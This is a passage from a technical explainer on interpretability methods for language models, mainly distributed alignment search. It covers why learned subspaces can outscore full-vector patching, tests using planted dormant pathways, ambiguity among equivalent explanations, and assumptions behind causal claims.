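In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which successful swaps depend on a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore added such pathways to GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stay inactive on every prompt in the test set, but an intervention can activate them by pushing later activations beyond their natural range. Switching the pathways off shows which swaps depended on them.

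One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a prompt such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen trained DAS on the modified models for this task. In the three designs whose planted pathways either are new neurons or can push existing ones outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successful swaps got most of their effect from those pathways. On subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen made the pathways easy to exploit, so these figures show how DAS behaves when a shortcut exists but don't measure how common shortcuts are.

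Measuring how far a swapped state lies from natural states did not reveal whether the swap had switched on an unused pathway. On the pronoun task, successful swaps that needed a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than the other successful swaps. A small change can be enough to trigger such a pathway, while the model's own mechanism may require a larger one.

Liu and Chen instead test what happens after the swap. They limit each later neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer and measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In those three designs, this test scored 0.82 to 1.00 at identifying the successful swaps that needed a planted pathway, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a fourth design, where every neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination of values is unnatural, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the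 three larger models. A version that also restricts combinations did better in some cases, but none of the tests was reliable for Qwen on the pronoun task.

Liu and Chen also tried a remedy in GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers during DAS training. On the pronoun task, the penalty reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on the planted pathways from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they prevented DAS from using the main directions that carry the real signal, the penalty made false successes rarer but did not eliminate them. The success rate fell from 66% to 17% in one design and by less in the other two, and at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

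Liu and Chen then applied the range test to the original models, without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful swaps by full-vector patching or ordinary DAS depended strongly on neurons outside their natural range, except in Qwen when they barred DAS from using the direction it had originally found and the leading principal component. On subject-verb agreement, 49 of Qwen's 154 successes then depended strongly on such neurons, although without planted pathways there is no way to confirm that the mechanism was wrong. The low rates elsewhere are good evidence against pathways that push single neurons out of range, but weak evidence against unnatural combinations, because the same criterion caught at most 2.6% of those when they were planted.

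## Why can a learned subspace have a larger effect than the whole vector?

In published results, swapping a learned subspace often changes the output more than swapping the whole activation vector, even though the subspace is only part of that vector. On the grammar tasks of CausalGym, distributed alignment search (DAS) swaps a single direction, yet its score is typically two to three times that of full-vector patching at all nine model sizes. One task contrasts "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown any" with a version that begins with "The" and ends in "some". For the Pythia model with 31 million parameters, Arora and colleagues report scores of 5.16 for DAS and 2.09 for the whole vector, which correspond to changing the odds between "any" and "some" by factors of about 174 and 8.

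Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a similar result for sentiment in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They trained DAS to find one direction that separates positive from negative film reviews. Their prompts had the form "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the source input reversed the sentiment. A score of 0% means the swap had no effect, and 100% means it moved the model's preference between a positive and a negative word to its level on the source input. In Pythia-1.4b, the DAS direction scored 109.8%, compared with 71.1% for the weights of a linear probe and 73.9% for the difference between the average positive and negative activations.

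A subspace can't hold more of a variable than the whole vector that contains it, so these scores don't measure how much of a variable a site holds. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that most of the subspace's extra effect comes from the DAS training objective, which rewards a larger effect without limit.

### A sum with negative terms

Let $z$ be the model's score for the source's answer minus its score for the base's answer. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the source's activation vector minus the base's. Let $w$ be the gradient of $z$ with respect to the activation vector, which Tanyel and Ayvaz take at the midpoint between $h_s$ and $h_b$. To a first-order (linear) approximation, adding a vector $v$ to $h_b$ changes $z$ by $w \cdot v$.

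Full-vector patching adds all of $\Delta$, so its effect is $w \cdot \Delta$. Swapping along a direction $d$ of length 1 adds only $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$, and its effect is

$$e(d) = (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta).$$

Now take a full set of directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$ at right angles to each other. Their effects add up to the effect of the whole vector:

$$\sum_{j} (w \cdot d_j)(d_j \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta.$$

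Some of the terms can be negative, so one direction can have a larger effect than the whole vector. This happens exactly when the combined effect of the other directions pushes the output back towards the answer for the base input. The same holds for subspaces with more dimensions.

For example, in two dimensions, suppose that the variable lies along the first coordinate, so $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and that later layers respond equally to both coordinates, so $w = (1, 1)$.

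| Part swapped | $w \cdot d$ | $d \cdot \Delta$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | – | – | 1 |
| Direction of the variable, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$, (0.924, 0.383) | 1.307 | 0.924 | 1.207 |
| At right angles to the halfway direction, (−0.383, 0.924) | 0.541 | −0.383 | −0.207 |
| Direction of the gradient, (0.707, 0.707) | 1.414 | 0.707 | 1 |

The halfway direction has the largest effect, and its effect and that of the perpendicular direction add up to 1. But it describes the variable less well than (1, 0) does. Swapping along it moves the first coordinate by 0.854 and the second by 0.354, although the change of input doesn't affect the second coordinate at all. The later layers also respond to this second movement, which makes the effect larger. The perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207 because swapping along it moves the second coordinate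 back by 0.354, not because a mechanism in the network opposes the variable.

Swapping part of a vector can also have a larger effect than swapping all of it for a legitimate reason. In the two-neuron network for "p and q", swapping $p$ alone can change the answer to "true" where swapping the whole vector leaves it at "false", because the rest of the vector holds the value of $q$, which pushes the output back. The arithmetic can't distinguish this case from the previous one, so a larger effect is neither proof of a fault nor evidence of a cleaner variable.

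### How large the excess can be

For a single pair of inputs, the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ always has the largest first-order effect. If $\theta$ is the angle between them and the whole vector has a positive effect, the ratio of the largest effect to that of the whole vector is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right).$$

This gives 1.21 at 45 degrees, 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.38 at 80 degrees. The excess is zero only when $\Delta$ and $w$ point the same way.

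The formula is exact for the three-neuron network with a dormant neuron because that network is linear. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, patching along the halfway direction would change the output to 9.3, well past the source's value. Patching along the misleading direction gave exactly 5, the same as patching the whole vector. A direction can therefore use a dormant pathway without having a larger effect than the whole vector, and in that case comparing effect sizes would not reveal the pathway.

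With many pairs of inputs, the same direction $d$ is used for every pair. To first order, its average effect is $d^\top M d$, where $M$ is the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w\Delta^\top + \Delta w^\top)$ over the pairs. The largest eigenvalue of $M$ is the largest average effect any direction can have, and the sum of the eigenvalues is the average effect of the whole vector. Both can be calculated before any training.

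### What the whole vector can be compared with

Full-vector patching reproduces the source's output exactly when it replaces the final token's vector at the last layer. It also does so when it replaces the vectors at all positions of one layer, provided that the two inputs have the same length and their tokens line up. In both cases, everything the rest of the network uses comes from the source run, so the effect equals that of replacing the input, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call the total effect, $T$. If patching along a learned direction at such a site has an effect larger than $T$, it moves the output further than the source input does.

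Patching a single position in an earlier layer is different, because later layers also use information from the other positions. In the film review, the base and source differ in both the adjective and the verb. When Tanyel and Ayvaz patched either word alone in an early layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the answer moved about half as far as when they patched the whole layer. Mixing source vectors at some positions with base vectors at others can also move the answer by more than $T$. In Pythia-410m, swapping the whole vectors at the adjective and verb moved it by as much as 121.7% of $T$. For a subspace at a single position, the appropriate comparison is therefore the measured effect of patching the full vector there, not $T$.

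### Changing only the loss

DAS usually minimizes cross-entropy, which falls as the predicted answer becomes more probable. Suppose the model gives "terrible" a probability of 60% on the source input. A swap that reproduces the source run exactly has a cross-entropy of 0.51. Swapping along another direction that raises the probability to 90% reduces the loss to 0.11, so training moves toward that direction. The objective that Tigges and colleagues used, the difference between the two answers' scores, has no upper limit.

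To test whether this explains the excess, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS from the same starting directions with different losses. They used 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and 90 tasks, including grammar, sentiment, facts about cities and indirect object identification (IOI). This gave 1,168 usable combinations of model and task. They trained one direction in the last layer's vector at the final token, where full-vector patching has exactly the effect $T$.

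With a cross-entropy loss, the learned direction's effect exceeded $T$ in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations, and the median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times $T$ across models. With a squared-error loss that penalized effects both above and below $T$, the median distance from $T$ was only 3.0%. Only the loss changed, so the size of the learned direction's effect relative to $T$ depends mainly on the loss.

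The size of the excess also fits the theory. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the average change of state and the gradient was 79.7 degrees, and the formula predicts a largest effect of 3.3 times $T$ at that angle. When calculated separately for each task before training, the prediction was within a few percent of the largest effect found by search. Subspaces trained with cross-entropy reached a median of 76% to 97% of the largest effect, depending on the model.

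In almost all the cases where a larger effect was available but training with cross-entropy didn't exceed $T$, the base answer was "ever", which the models already gave a probability of less than 1%. A direction could increase the odds by making "ever" even less likely, but this hardly changes the cross-entropy, so training did little to favor it. In IOI with twenty names, no single direction could reach $T$, because each pair of names requires a different change. With 16 dimensions, DAS exceeded $T$ in every model.

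The learned subspace still had a larger effect than the whole vector when Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt CausalGym's number agreement pairs so that only the number changed. The original pairs change more than number. For example, they may pair plural "senators" with singular "minister". Swapping the whole vector could therefore have changed another feature that pushed the output back, as $q$ does in the two-neuron network. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. These results rule out the noun as the cause, but not some other property of plural words that always accompanies number.

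Testing on new examples doesn't remove the excess either, because a direction that pushes every input too far in the same way will also do so on inputs absent from training. On held-out prompts about facts concerning cities and other entities, DAS exceeded $T$ in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could exceed it. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different grammatical construction or template, but mainly because no direction had a larger effect than the whole vector on those sentences.

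### How a swap can redirect attention

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with full-vector patching at 18,221 sites earlier in the network, using six models with up to 1 billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of these sites, where the median excess was 0.14 times $T$.

At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output but full-vector patching had no significant positive effect, even when the researchers also swapped one other part of the sentence to reveal any joint effect. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times $T$, but a map of DAS scores alone would mark the sites as part of the model's computation.

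Much of the excess comes from changes in attention. An attention head gives each position a score and draws more information from positions with high scores. If $a$ is the direction in which the activation vector at some position raises its score, swapping the whole vector changes the score by $a \cdot \Delta$. Swapping along $d$ changes it by $(a \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$, which has the same form as the effect on the output. Even if $a \cdot \Delta = 0$, so that swapping the whole vector doesn't change the score, swapping along a direction between $a$ and $\Delta$ raises it. Later tokens then receive information from a position that would normally contribute little to them.

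To measure this contribution, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the swaps with all later attention weights fixed at their values in the base run. This removed 58% of the total DAS excess but left 90% of the total effect of full-vector patching. The formula for the attention score shows how such a change is possible, but it was no better than simple measures, such as the size of $\Delta$, at predicting where attention mattered.

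These effects resemble the harmful divergence that Grant and colleagues describe, in which a swap activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. They can occur without a large departure from natural states. The step $(d \cdot \Delta)\,d$ is never longer than $\Delta$, so a swap along $d$ can redirect attention while changing the vector less than a full swap does.

Using $T$ as the loss target doesn't solve the problem at these sites, because most of them contribute only part of the total effect. With that target, the squared error still produced a median excess of 0.09 times $T$. When the target was the effect of full-vector patching at the same site, the learned effect stayed close to it, partly because the loss trains the subspace to match that effect.

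Directions computed without training provide stronger evidence. Outside IOI, swapping along the difference between the average activations for the two answers had 0.88 times the total effect of full-vector patching, and swapping along the average gradient had 0.93 times. Swapping along the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times the effect. So the excess depends on which direction is swapped, and training on cross-entropy is one way to find a direction that produces it.

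### Matching the source's output instead

Another way to remove the reward for overshooting is to train the swap to reproduce the source's whole output distribution. Concept DAS, or CDAS, does this. Yuntai Bao, who developed it with colleagues, explains the idea in *Concept Distributed Alignment Search for Faithful Representation Steering* (2026). Asked which country New York is in, a model may divide its probability between "the U.S.", "the United States" and "America". Ordinary DAS uses one fixed answer as the label and rewards the swap for moving all the probability there. CDAS minimizes

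$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(p(\cdot \mid b,\ h_b \leftarrow h')\ \|\ p(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. An answer with several tokens has one such term per token.

At the last layer, CDAS had a median effect between 0.91 and 1.06 times $T$ in each model, much closer to the network's own effect than cross-entropy's was, but individual results ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times $T$. Earlier in the network, CDAS also changed the output at most of the sites where full-vector patching had no significant effect, because its target is the output of the complete source run rather than that one site's contribution.

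Bao recommends CDAS for steering, which means deliberately changing a model's behavior by altering its activations, and reports that it does this while preserving the model's general abilities. Bao first presented CDAS as a way to locate causal variables, but discussions with reviewers exposed a mistake. Suppose the base offers the options A to D, with C correct, and the source offers E to H, with F correct. Transferring the position of the correct option should make the model answer B, the second option in the base. But the source run gives B almost no probability, because B isn't among its options, so its output distribution can't be used to train the swap to produce B. Ordinary DAS avoids this problem by taking B from the causal model, and Programmable Semantic Interventions does so by first translating the source's output into a position.

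Bao tested CDAS on Gemma-2 2B with the tasks from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. The table gives the percentage interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the multiple-choice questions, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | CDAS | DAS | Full-vector patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, color questions | 89 (95) | 95 (97) | 61 (100) |
| Answer letter, science questions | 93 (97) | 88 (94) | 63 (100) |
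| Position of right option, color questions | 63 (77) | 77 (93) | 44 (77) |
| Position of right option, science questions | 42 (61) | 76 (88) | 43 (74) |

CDAS performs about as well as DAS on the letter, which is the output itself, but worse on the position, which is an internal variable. On the carry in two-digit addition, CDAS averaged only 27%, with 31% at its best layer, which is no better than full-vector patching. Bao concludes that CDAS is suitable only for variables directly tied to the output.

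### Another look at the published scores

Tanyel and Ayvaz also found an error in CausalGym's released code, which swaps the token positions of base and source. On 19 of the 29 tasks, this often makes the code read the wrong token. They corrected the error and reran those tasks in the five Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. Difference in means rose from 58–78% of the full-vector score to 96–98%, and linear probes reached 96–100%. DAS still scored a median of 1.9 to 3.7 times the full-vector score. In these models, the error therefore explained part of the published gap between DAS and the simpler methods, and most of the remaining gap was DAS's excess over the whole vector.

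Finding better sites does not explain DAS's lead over full-vector patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models and looked at the site where DAS did best in each layer. Full-vector patching did about as well there as at its own best site.

On the task with "No" and "any", the results supported the published account of how information moves through Pythia-1b. The negation passes from the first word to "that", then to "has" and finally to the main verb, and full-vector patching has its largest effects along the same path. But DAS also had an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 times $T$ at the first word in layers 6 to 8, where patching the whole vector gave at most 0.06. Fixing the attention weights removed at least 97% of that DAS effect. Apparently, the model had already moved the information to later words, and DAS drew attention back to the first word.

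The 109.8% sentiment result could be due to chance. The code that produced it patches the direction at every position of a layer, where patching the whole vector must score exactly 100%, but the test used fewer than 30 prompts and reported the best layer. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code, Pythia-1.4b scored 114.7%, with an uncertainty range from 85% to 137%. Of seven models, only Pythia-410m showed signs of a real excess. It scored 198.8%, but its range included 100% after a correction for the small sample. The training had also acted only on the adjective, so its objective had not directly rewarded an effect above 100% across the whole layer.

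In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Tigges and colleagues found that the probe and the difference in means pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The DAS direction was about 30 degrees away from both. A loss that rewards larger effects would produce this tilt, but it could also mean that DAS had found a better direction. On real film reviews, the DAS direction reversed the model's prediction in 53.5% of cases, compared with 17% for the other two.

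Scores based on IIA are affected too, but less visibly. At the last layer, DAS was significantly more accurate than full-vector patching in about half of the cases where the effect of DAS exceeded $T$. Once both methods get every pair right, IIA can't show that one of them moves the output too far. In benchmarks where a swap must transfer one variable and leave the others unchanged, full-vector patching is expected to fail, so a higher score for DAS there may reflect a real separation of variables.

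### Checking a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting every learned effect next to that of full-vector patching at the same site:

1. Measure the whole vector's effect, both alone and in combination with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, and keep the larger contribution.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the ratio is clearly above 1, don't count the excess as additional evidence that the site holds the variable.
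3. If the whole vector has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention fixed in every case. The procedure takes at most five patched runs per test pair and works for a direction found by any method. The table shows its results for DAS directions in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects as multiples of $T$. The first four rows come from the film review, and the last comes from a prompt about a doctor and a vaccination.

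| Site | Whole vector | DAS | DAS with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Final token, last layer | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| "very", layer 12 | about 0 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

"Cherished" in layer 10 has a far larger effect than "sweet" in layer 2 when measured with DAS, but a smaller one when the whole vector is patched. Nearly all of the subspace's extra effect over the whole vector depends on attention at "cherished", but none of it does at the final token, because there is no later layer where attention could change.

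The reference covers only the last token of each part of the sentence and at most one other part, so it misses effects that depend on several positions at once. A low value for the whole vector is therefore weaker evidence against a site when a variable is spread over many tokens. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only base models, without instruction tuning, and they trained only single directions inside the network. The first-order theory is accurate at the last layer of most models but less accurate at earlier layers, where DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites. The additive rule applies to orthogonal subspaces and may not hold for sparse autoencoder features or non-linear maps, although researchers can still compare those with the whole vector.

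Passing the check also doesn't identify the right direction. In the two-dimensional example, the direction of the variable and the direction of the gradient are 45 degrees apart, but both have an effect of exactly 1, the same as the whole vector.

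## How many subspaces and algorithms can fit the same network?

A score cannot always pick out one subspace. It also cannot always pick out one algorithm, because two hypotheses about what a subspace holds may predict the same output on every pair of inputs. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot distinguish. The tests can settle a question only if its answer is the same under every hypothesis in the class.

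### Turning the axes

The swap $h' = h_b + PP^\top(h_s - h_b)$ depends on the learned matrix $P$ only through $PP^\top$. If $O$ is any orthogonal $k \times k$ matrix, replacing $P$ with $PO$ gives

$$(PO)(PO)^\top = P\,OO^\top P^\top = PP^\top,$$

so every swap has the same result as before. For a subspace of 16 directions, this leaves 120 angles that no number of input pairs can determine.

Comparing two training runs column by column can therefore make identical subspaces look different. For example, one run might learn the columns $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and another might learn $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. Both pairs span the same plane, but no column from one run has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with a column from the other. *Arithmetic in the Wild* avoids this by using the principal angles between the subspaces. If $A$ and $B$ hold the columns from the two runs, the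 singular values of $A^\top B$ are the cosines of these angles, starting with the closest pair of directions. Both values are 1 in this example.

The average ranges from 0, when the subspaces are at right angles, to 1, when they are identical or one contains the other. Two random 16-dimensional subspaces of Llama's 4,096-dimensional vector space average about 0.05. In layers 16 to 20, the subspaces for the results of different arithmetic tasks overlapped far more than random ones, which is consistent with the successful swaps between tasks.

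Sparse autoencoders show a similar pattern. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that many individual features rarely reappear when training starts from a different random seed, but that the subspaces they span do.

### Spare directions

Now add a direction $n$ of length 1, at right angles to the columns of $P$. The swap changes by

$$n\,n^\top(h_s - h_b).$$

Adding a direction $n$ to the swapped subspace doesn't change the patched activation vector if base and source don't differ along $n$. If they do differ, the vector changes, but the output stays the same if movement along $n$ has no effect on later layers. In both cases the larger subspace gets the same score as the smaller one, so the score doesn't determine the subspace's size.

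The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues has roughly 300 training pairs about colors, so the differences between source and base span at most that many of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions at a given site. A researcher could add almost 2,000 spare directions to a 16-dimensional subspace without changing any training swap. On new questions, source and base might differ along some of these directions, and the swap would then transfer something unintended.

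A learned size is therefore weak evidence of how much of the vector a variable occupies. Dalton's two unsuccessful searches for the carry both selected about half the vector, but that doesn't mean the carry occupies half of it.

Looking for the smallest subspace that keeps the score removes spare directions, but it doesn't fix the orientation of those that remain. Tanyel and Ayvaz show how much freedom is left when training aims at a particular average effect $\tau$. To first order, every direction $d$ of length 1 with

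$$d^\top M d = \tau$$

is an equally good solution, where $M$ is the matrix that gives the average effect of each direction. A direction in $D$ dimensions has $D-1$ free angles, and this equation generally removes only one. Requiring the right effect on each pair separately removes more, provided that the pairs differ from one another in varied ways.

### When two hypotheses make the same prediction

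Even if the subspace is known exactly, its content may not be. Suppose a network computes $y = p \oplus q$, the "exclusive or" (XOR) of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One researcher thinks a subspace stores $p$, and another thinks it stores the finished answer $y$. After a swap, they expect

$$\text{stores } p:\ \ p_s \oplus q_b, \qquad\qquad \text{stores } y:\ \ p_s \oplus q_s.$$

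The predictions differ exactly when $q_b \neq q_s$. With $p = 0$ and $q = 0$ in the base, the possible sources give:

| Source $(p, q)$ | Output if the subspace stores $p$ | If it stores $q$ | If it stores the answer | If the swap has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If every source has $q = 0$, only the first two rows occur, and the columns for $p$ and the answer are identical. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trained on such pairs could find either variable and reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. With all four sources, any two columns differ in half the rows.

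A few separating pairs in a large test set are easy to overlook. If $q$ differs in 10% of the pairs, a subspace that stores the answer scores 90% on the test for $p$, which looks like a near success, but it scores zero on the separating pairs. In the addition test by Mueller and colleagues, the same kind of overlap made the tens digit of a sum look like a carry.

The data may not contain any separating pairs. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. A method will not recover sentiment or topic separately from such texts. Other ambiguities are harmless. For example, a subspace that stores $p$ and one that stores "not $p$" lead to the same output after every swap if the rest of the algorithm is adjusted to match, and the two descriptions differ only in what they call 0 and 1.

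### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined how many explanations fit a network when the search isn't restricted in advance. They trained networks on logic gates such as XOR and kept them small enough to search exhaustively. They compared two strategies. A researcher can start with the network, find a circuit that reproduces the output by itself, and then work out what each of its neurons computes. Or a researcher can start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that match its variables, as DAS does.

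| | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Parts of the network that compute the function alone | Logic formulas that compute the function |
| Next step | Label each neuron with a logic gate | Pair each intermediate variable with a group of neurons |
| Test | The gates match the activations on the test inputs | IIA of 100% |
| Explanations in one XOR network | 45,543, from 85 circuits | 159, from only two formulas |
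| Median number as hidden layers grow from 2 to 5 neurons | 38 to 910,000 | 8 to 3,700 |

Both formulas in the XOR network had mappings with a perfect score. Fewer than 2% of the networks of different sizes had exactly one such mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped the densest circuits.

Most candidates still failed the swap test. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas up to three levels deep, and only four had a valid mapping.

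The larger numbers also exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, but these contain only six different ways of dividing the neurons' activations into zeros and ones. Each division is shared by four interpretations, which give every neuron the same value on every input. For example, let $X$ mean "the inputs are not both 1" and $Y$ mean "neither input is 1". One interpretation labels a neuron "$X$ or $Y$", and another labels it "$X$". The two labels give different values only when $X$ is false and $Y$ is true, which no input can produce.

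A swap can produce that combination by taking $X$ from the input (1, 1) and $Y$ from (0, 0). This is probably one reason far fewer explanations passed the swap-based test.

Several mappings for one formula can be compatible. If a network computes a value in one layer and passes it on unchanged to the next, both layers hold it. Méloux and colleagues count the two locations as incompatible explanations, but a researcher tracing the flow of information would expect to find both. The ambiguity is more serious when different formulas get perfect scores on the same network.

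XOR is an unusually easy test to pass because two binary inputs allow only 16 ordered pairs of base and source. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer valid explanations, but the number did not fall significantly beyond four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' computation. This result is about circuits rather than swaps, and nobody can run the full search in a language model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

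They don't insist that an explanation be unique, since several may be adequate for predicting or controlling a network. But they conclude that current tests are not enough to identify the one algorithm that the network runs. They also conclude that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because their experiments didn't yield a single simplest one. They suggest also requiring an explanation to justify what it leaves out and to pass several kinds of test. Even then, it might be impossible to choose between explanations on the evidence, as with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

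### Causes that a swap misses

A swap can also miss a variable that the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a network copies its input $X$ to two neurons, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either is 1. If we only compare outputs, three circuits explain the network equally well: $A$ alone, $B$ alone, or both. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$, and no rule that treats them alike can break it.

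Interventions distinguish these circuits. Setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out the circuit with $B$ alone, and setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with $A$ alone. If some candidate matches every test result exactly, adding tests can rule out other candidates but cannot restore one that has failed.

Intervening on one neuron at a time can miss the role of both. With $X = 1$ in the base and $X = 0$ in the source, swapping $A$ alone leaves $B$ at 1, so the output doesn't change, and the same happens when swapping $B$ alone. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it. If all four pairs of base and source values of $X$ are equally common, the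 hypothesis that $X$ passes through a single variable has an IIA of 75% at either neuron and 100% at both together.

Mueller distinguishes simultaneous causes from backup attention heads, where swapping the active head can still reveal its role. Simultaneous causes are harder to find because nothing indicates which components to test together. Mueller notes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated them in a large language model. The effects of components in these models usually add up, so each one changes the output a little.

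A cause may also go undetected because its effects cancel. Mueller's example is a hiker who ducks to avoid a falling boulder. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking kept the hiker alive, but the boulder didn't keep the hiker alive. In a network, this happens if

$$b = a, \qquad c = -a, \qquad y = b + c.$$

Swapping $a$ changes $b$, and swapping $b$ changes the output $y$, but swapping $a$ leaves $y$ at zero.

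Searches that measure only effects on the final output can miss how a network builds an intermediate variable. An earlier study of Pythia-70M found a feature for continuing sequences such as 1, 2, 3, but the reported circuit included no inputs to it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on the feature itself instead of on the next word, and found earlier features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, and then for increasing sequences. Mueller recommends keeping some of these local effects, using more varied inputs, intervening in both directions and testing combinations of components.

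### Assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that researchers should state what must be true for their evidence to support one explanation over its rivals. They want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

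For DAS, they name two assumptions: the match between algorithm and network must hold under interventions, and the gradient search must find a real alignment rather than a statistical artifact. High IIA doesn't establish the second assumption, because the search was trained to produce high IIA. Sutter and colleagues show that the problem becomes extreme with unrestricted non-linear maps, which can match the network to almost any algorithm.

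Lin and Liu examined ten papers, including the original DAS paper and *Interpretability at Scale*. None had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed some of them. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section, but this is much weaker evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details. Between 19 and 26 of these papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between coders, offered a good score in place of an argument that the explanation was the right one.

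### Narrowing the choice

Researchers can reduce several of these ambiguities by planning for rival hypotheses before training. They can run each candidate algorithm on the available pairs and keep enough pairs on which the predictions differ. This takes little compute because it doesn't require running the network. They can then score every algorithm on the same pairs to see whether the favored one does better or all of them do well.

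Repeating the training from different seeds shows how much the result depends on the starting point. Dalton used three seeds for each search but kept only the best result, so the scores don't show whether the three subspaces agreed. Principal angles could measure agreement, but they can understate it when the subspaces include directions that don't matter. If two 16-dimensional subspaces share the eight directions that matter, and their other eight are at right angles, the average cosine is only 0.5. Every run can also find the same misleading direction if the loss rewards larger effects.

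Researchers can compare two subspaces without comparing their directions by using each subspace in the other's test, as Todd and colleagues did in their algebra network. Testing a subspace on a new task or a new kind of sentence also helps, because directions that did not vary during training may vary there.

A stricter definition of causal abstraction could exclude more algorithms. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, note that researchers have not agreed on which of several related definitions suits which situation. They propose a version in which each rule of the algorithm must match its own part of the network. For addition, the swaps would need to have the right effects, and some part of the network would also have to turn the states for the ones digits into the state for the carry. They leave open how often typical examples would meet this standard.

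If several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. This ambiguity matters more for some uses than for others. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require only the right subspace, whatever the orientation of its axes. Editing a particular piece of knowledge may require finding the individual components within that subspace, which the swaps alone cannot identify.

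## Do the maps have to be linear?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks only for linear subspaces, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function of the activation vector. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), an abstraction of one model carries over to any model obtained from the first by an invertible change of variables. Using only rotations therefore adds an assumption that the definition doesn't require, namely that networks store variables in linear subspaces.

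Sutter and colleagues distinguish three assumptions about how a network encodes causal variables. The early searches over groups of neurons assumed that each variable has its own neurons. DAS assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that each variable has its own linear subspace. The most permissive assumption is that a variable can be encoded in any form that an invertible function can isolate.

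The linear hypothesis is attractive because attention heads and feed-forward blocks begin by multiplying activation vectors by matrices, so they can easily extract a variable that lies along fixed directions. But networks as a whole compute non-linear functions, and Sutter and colleagues see no a priori reason why every variable should be encoded linearly.

### Circles and onions

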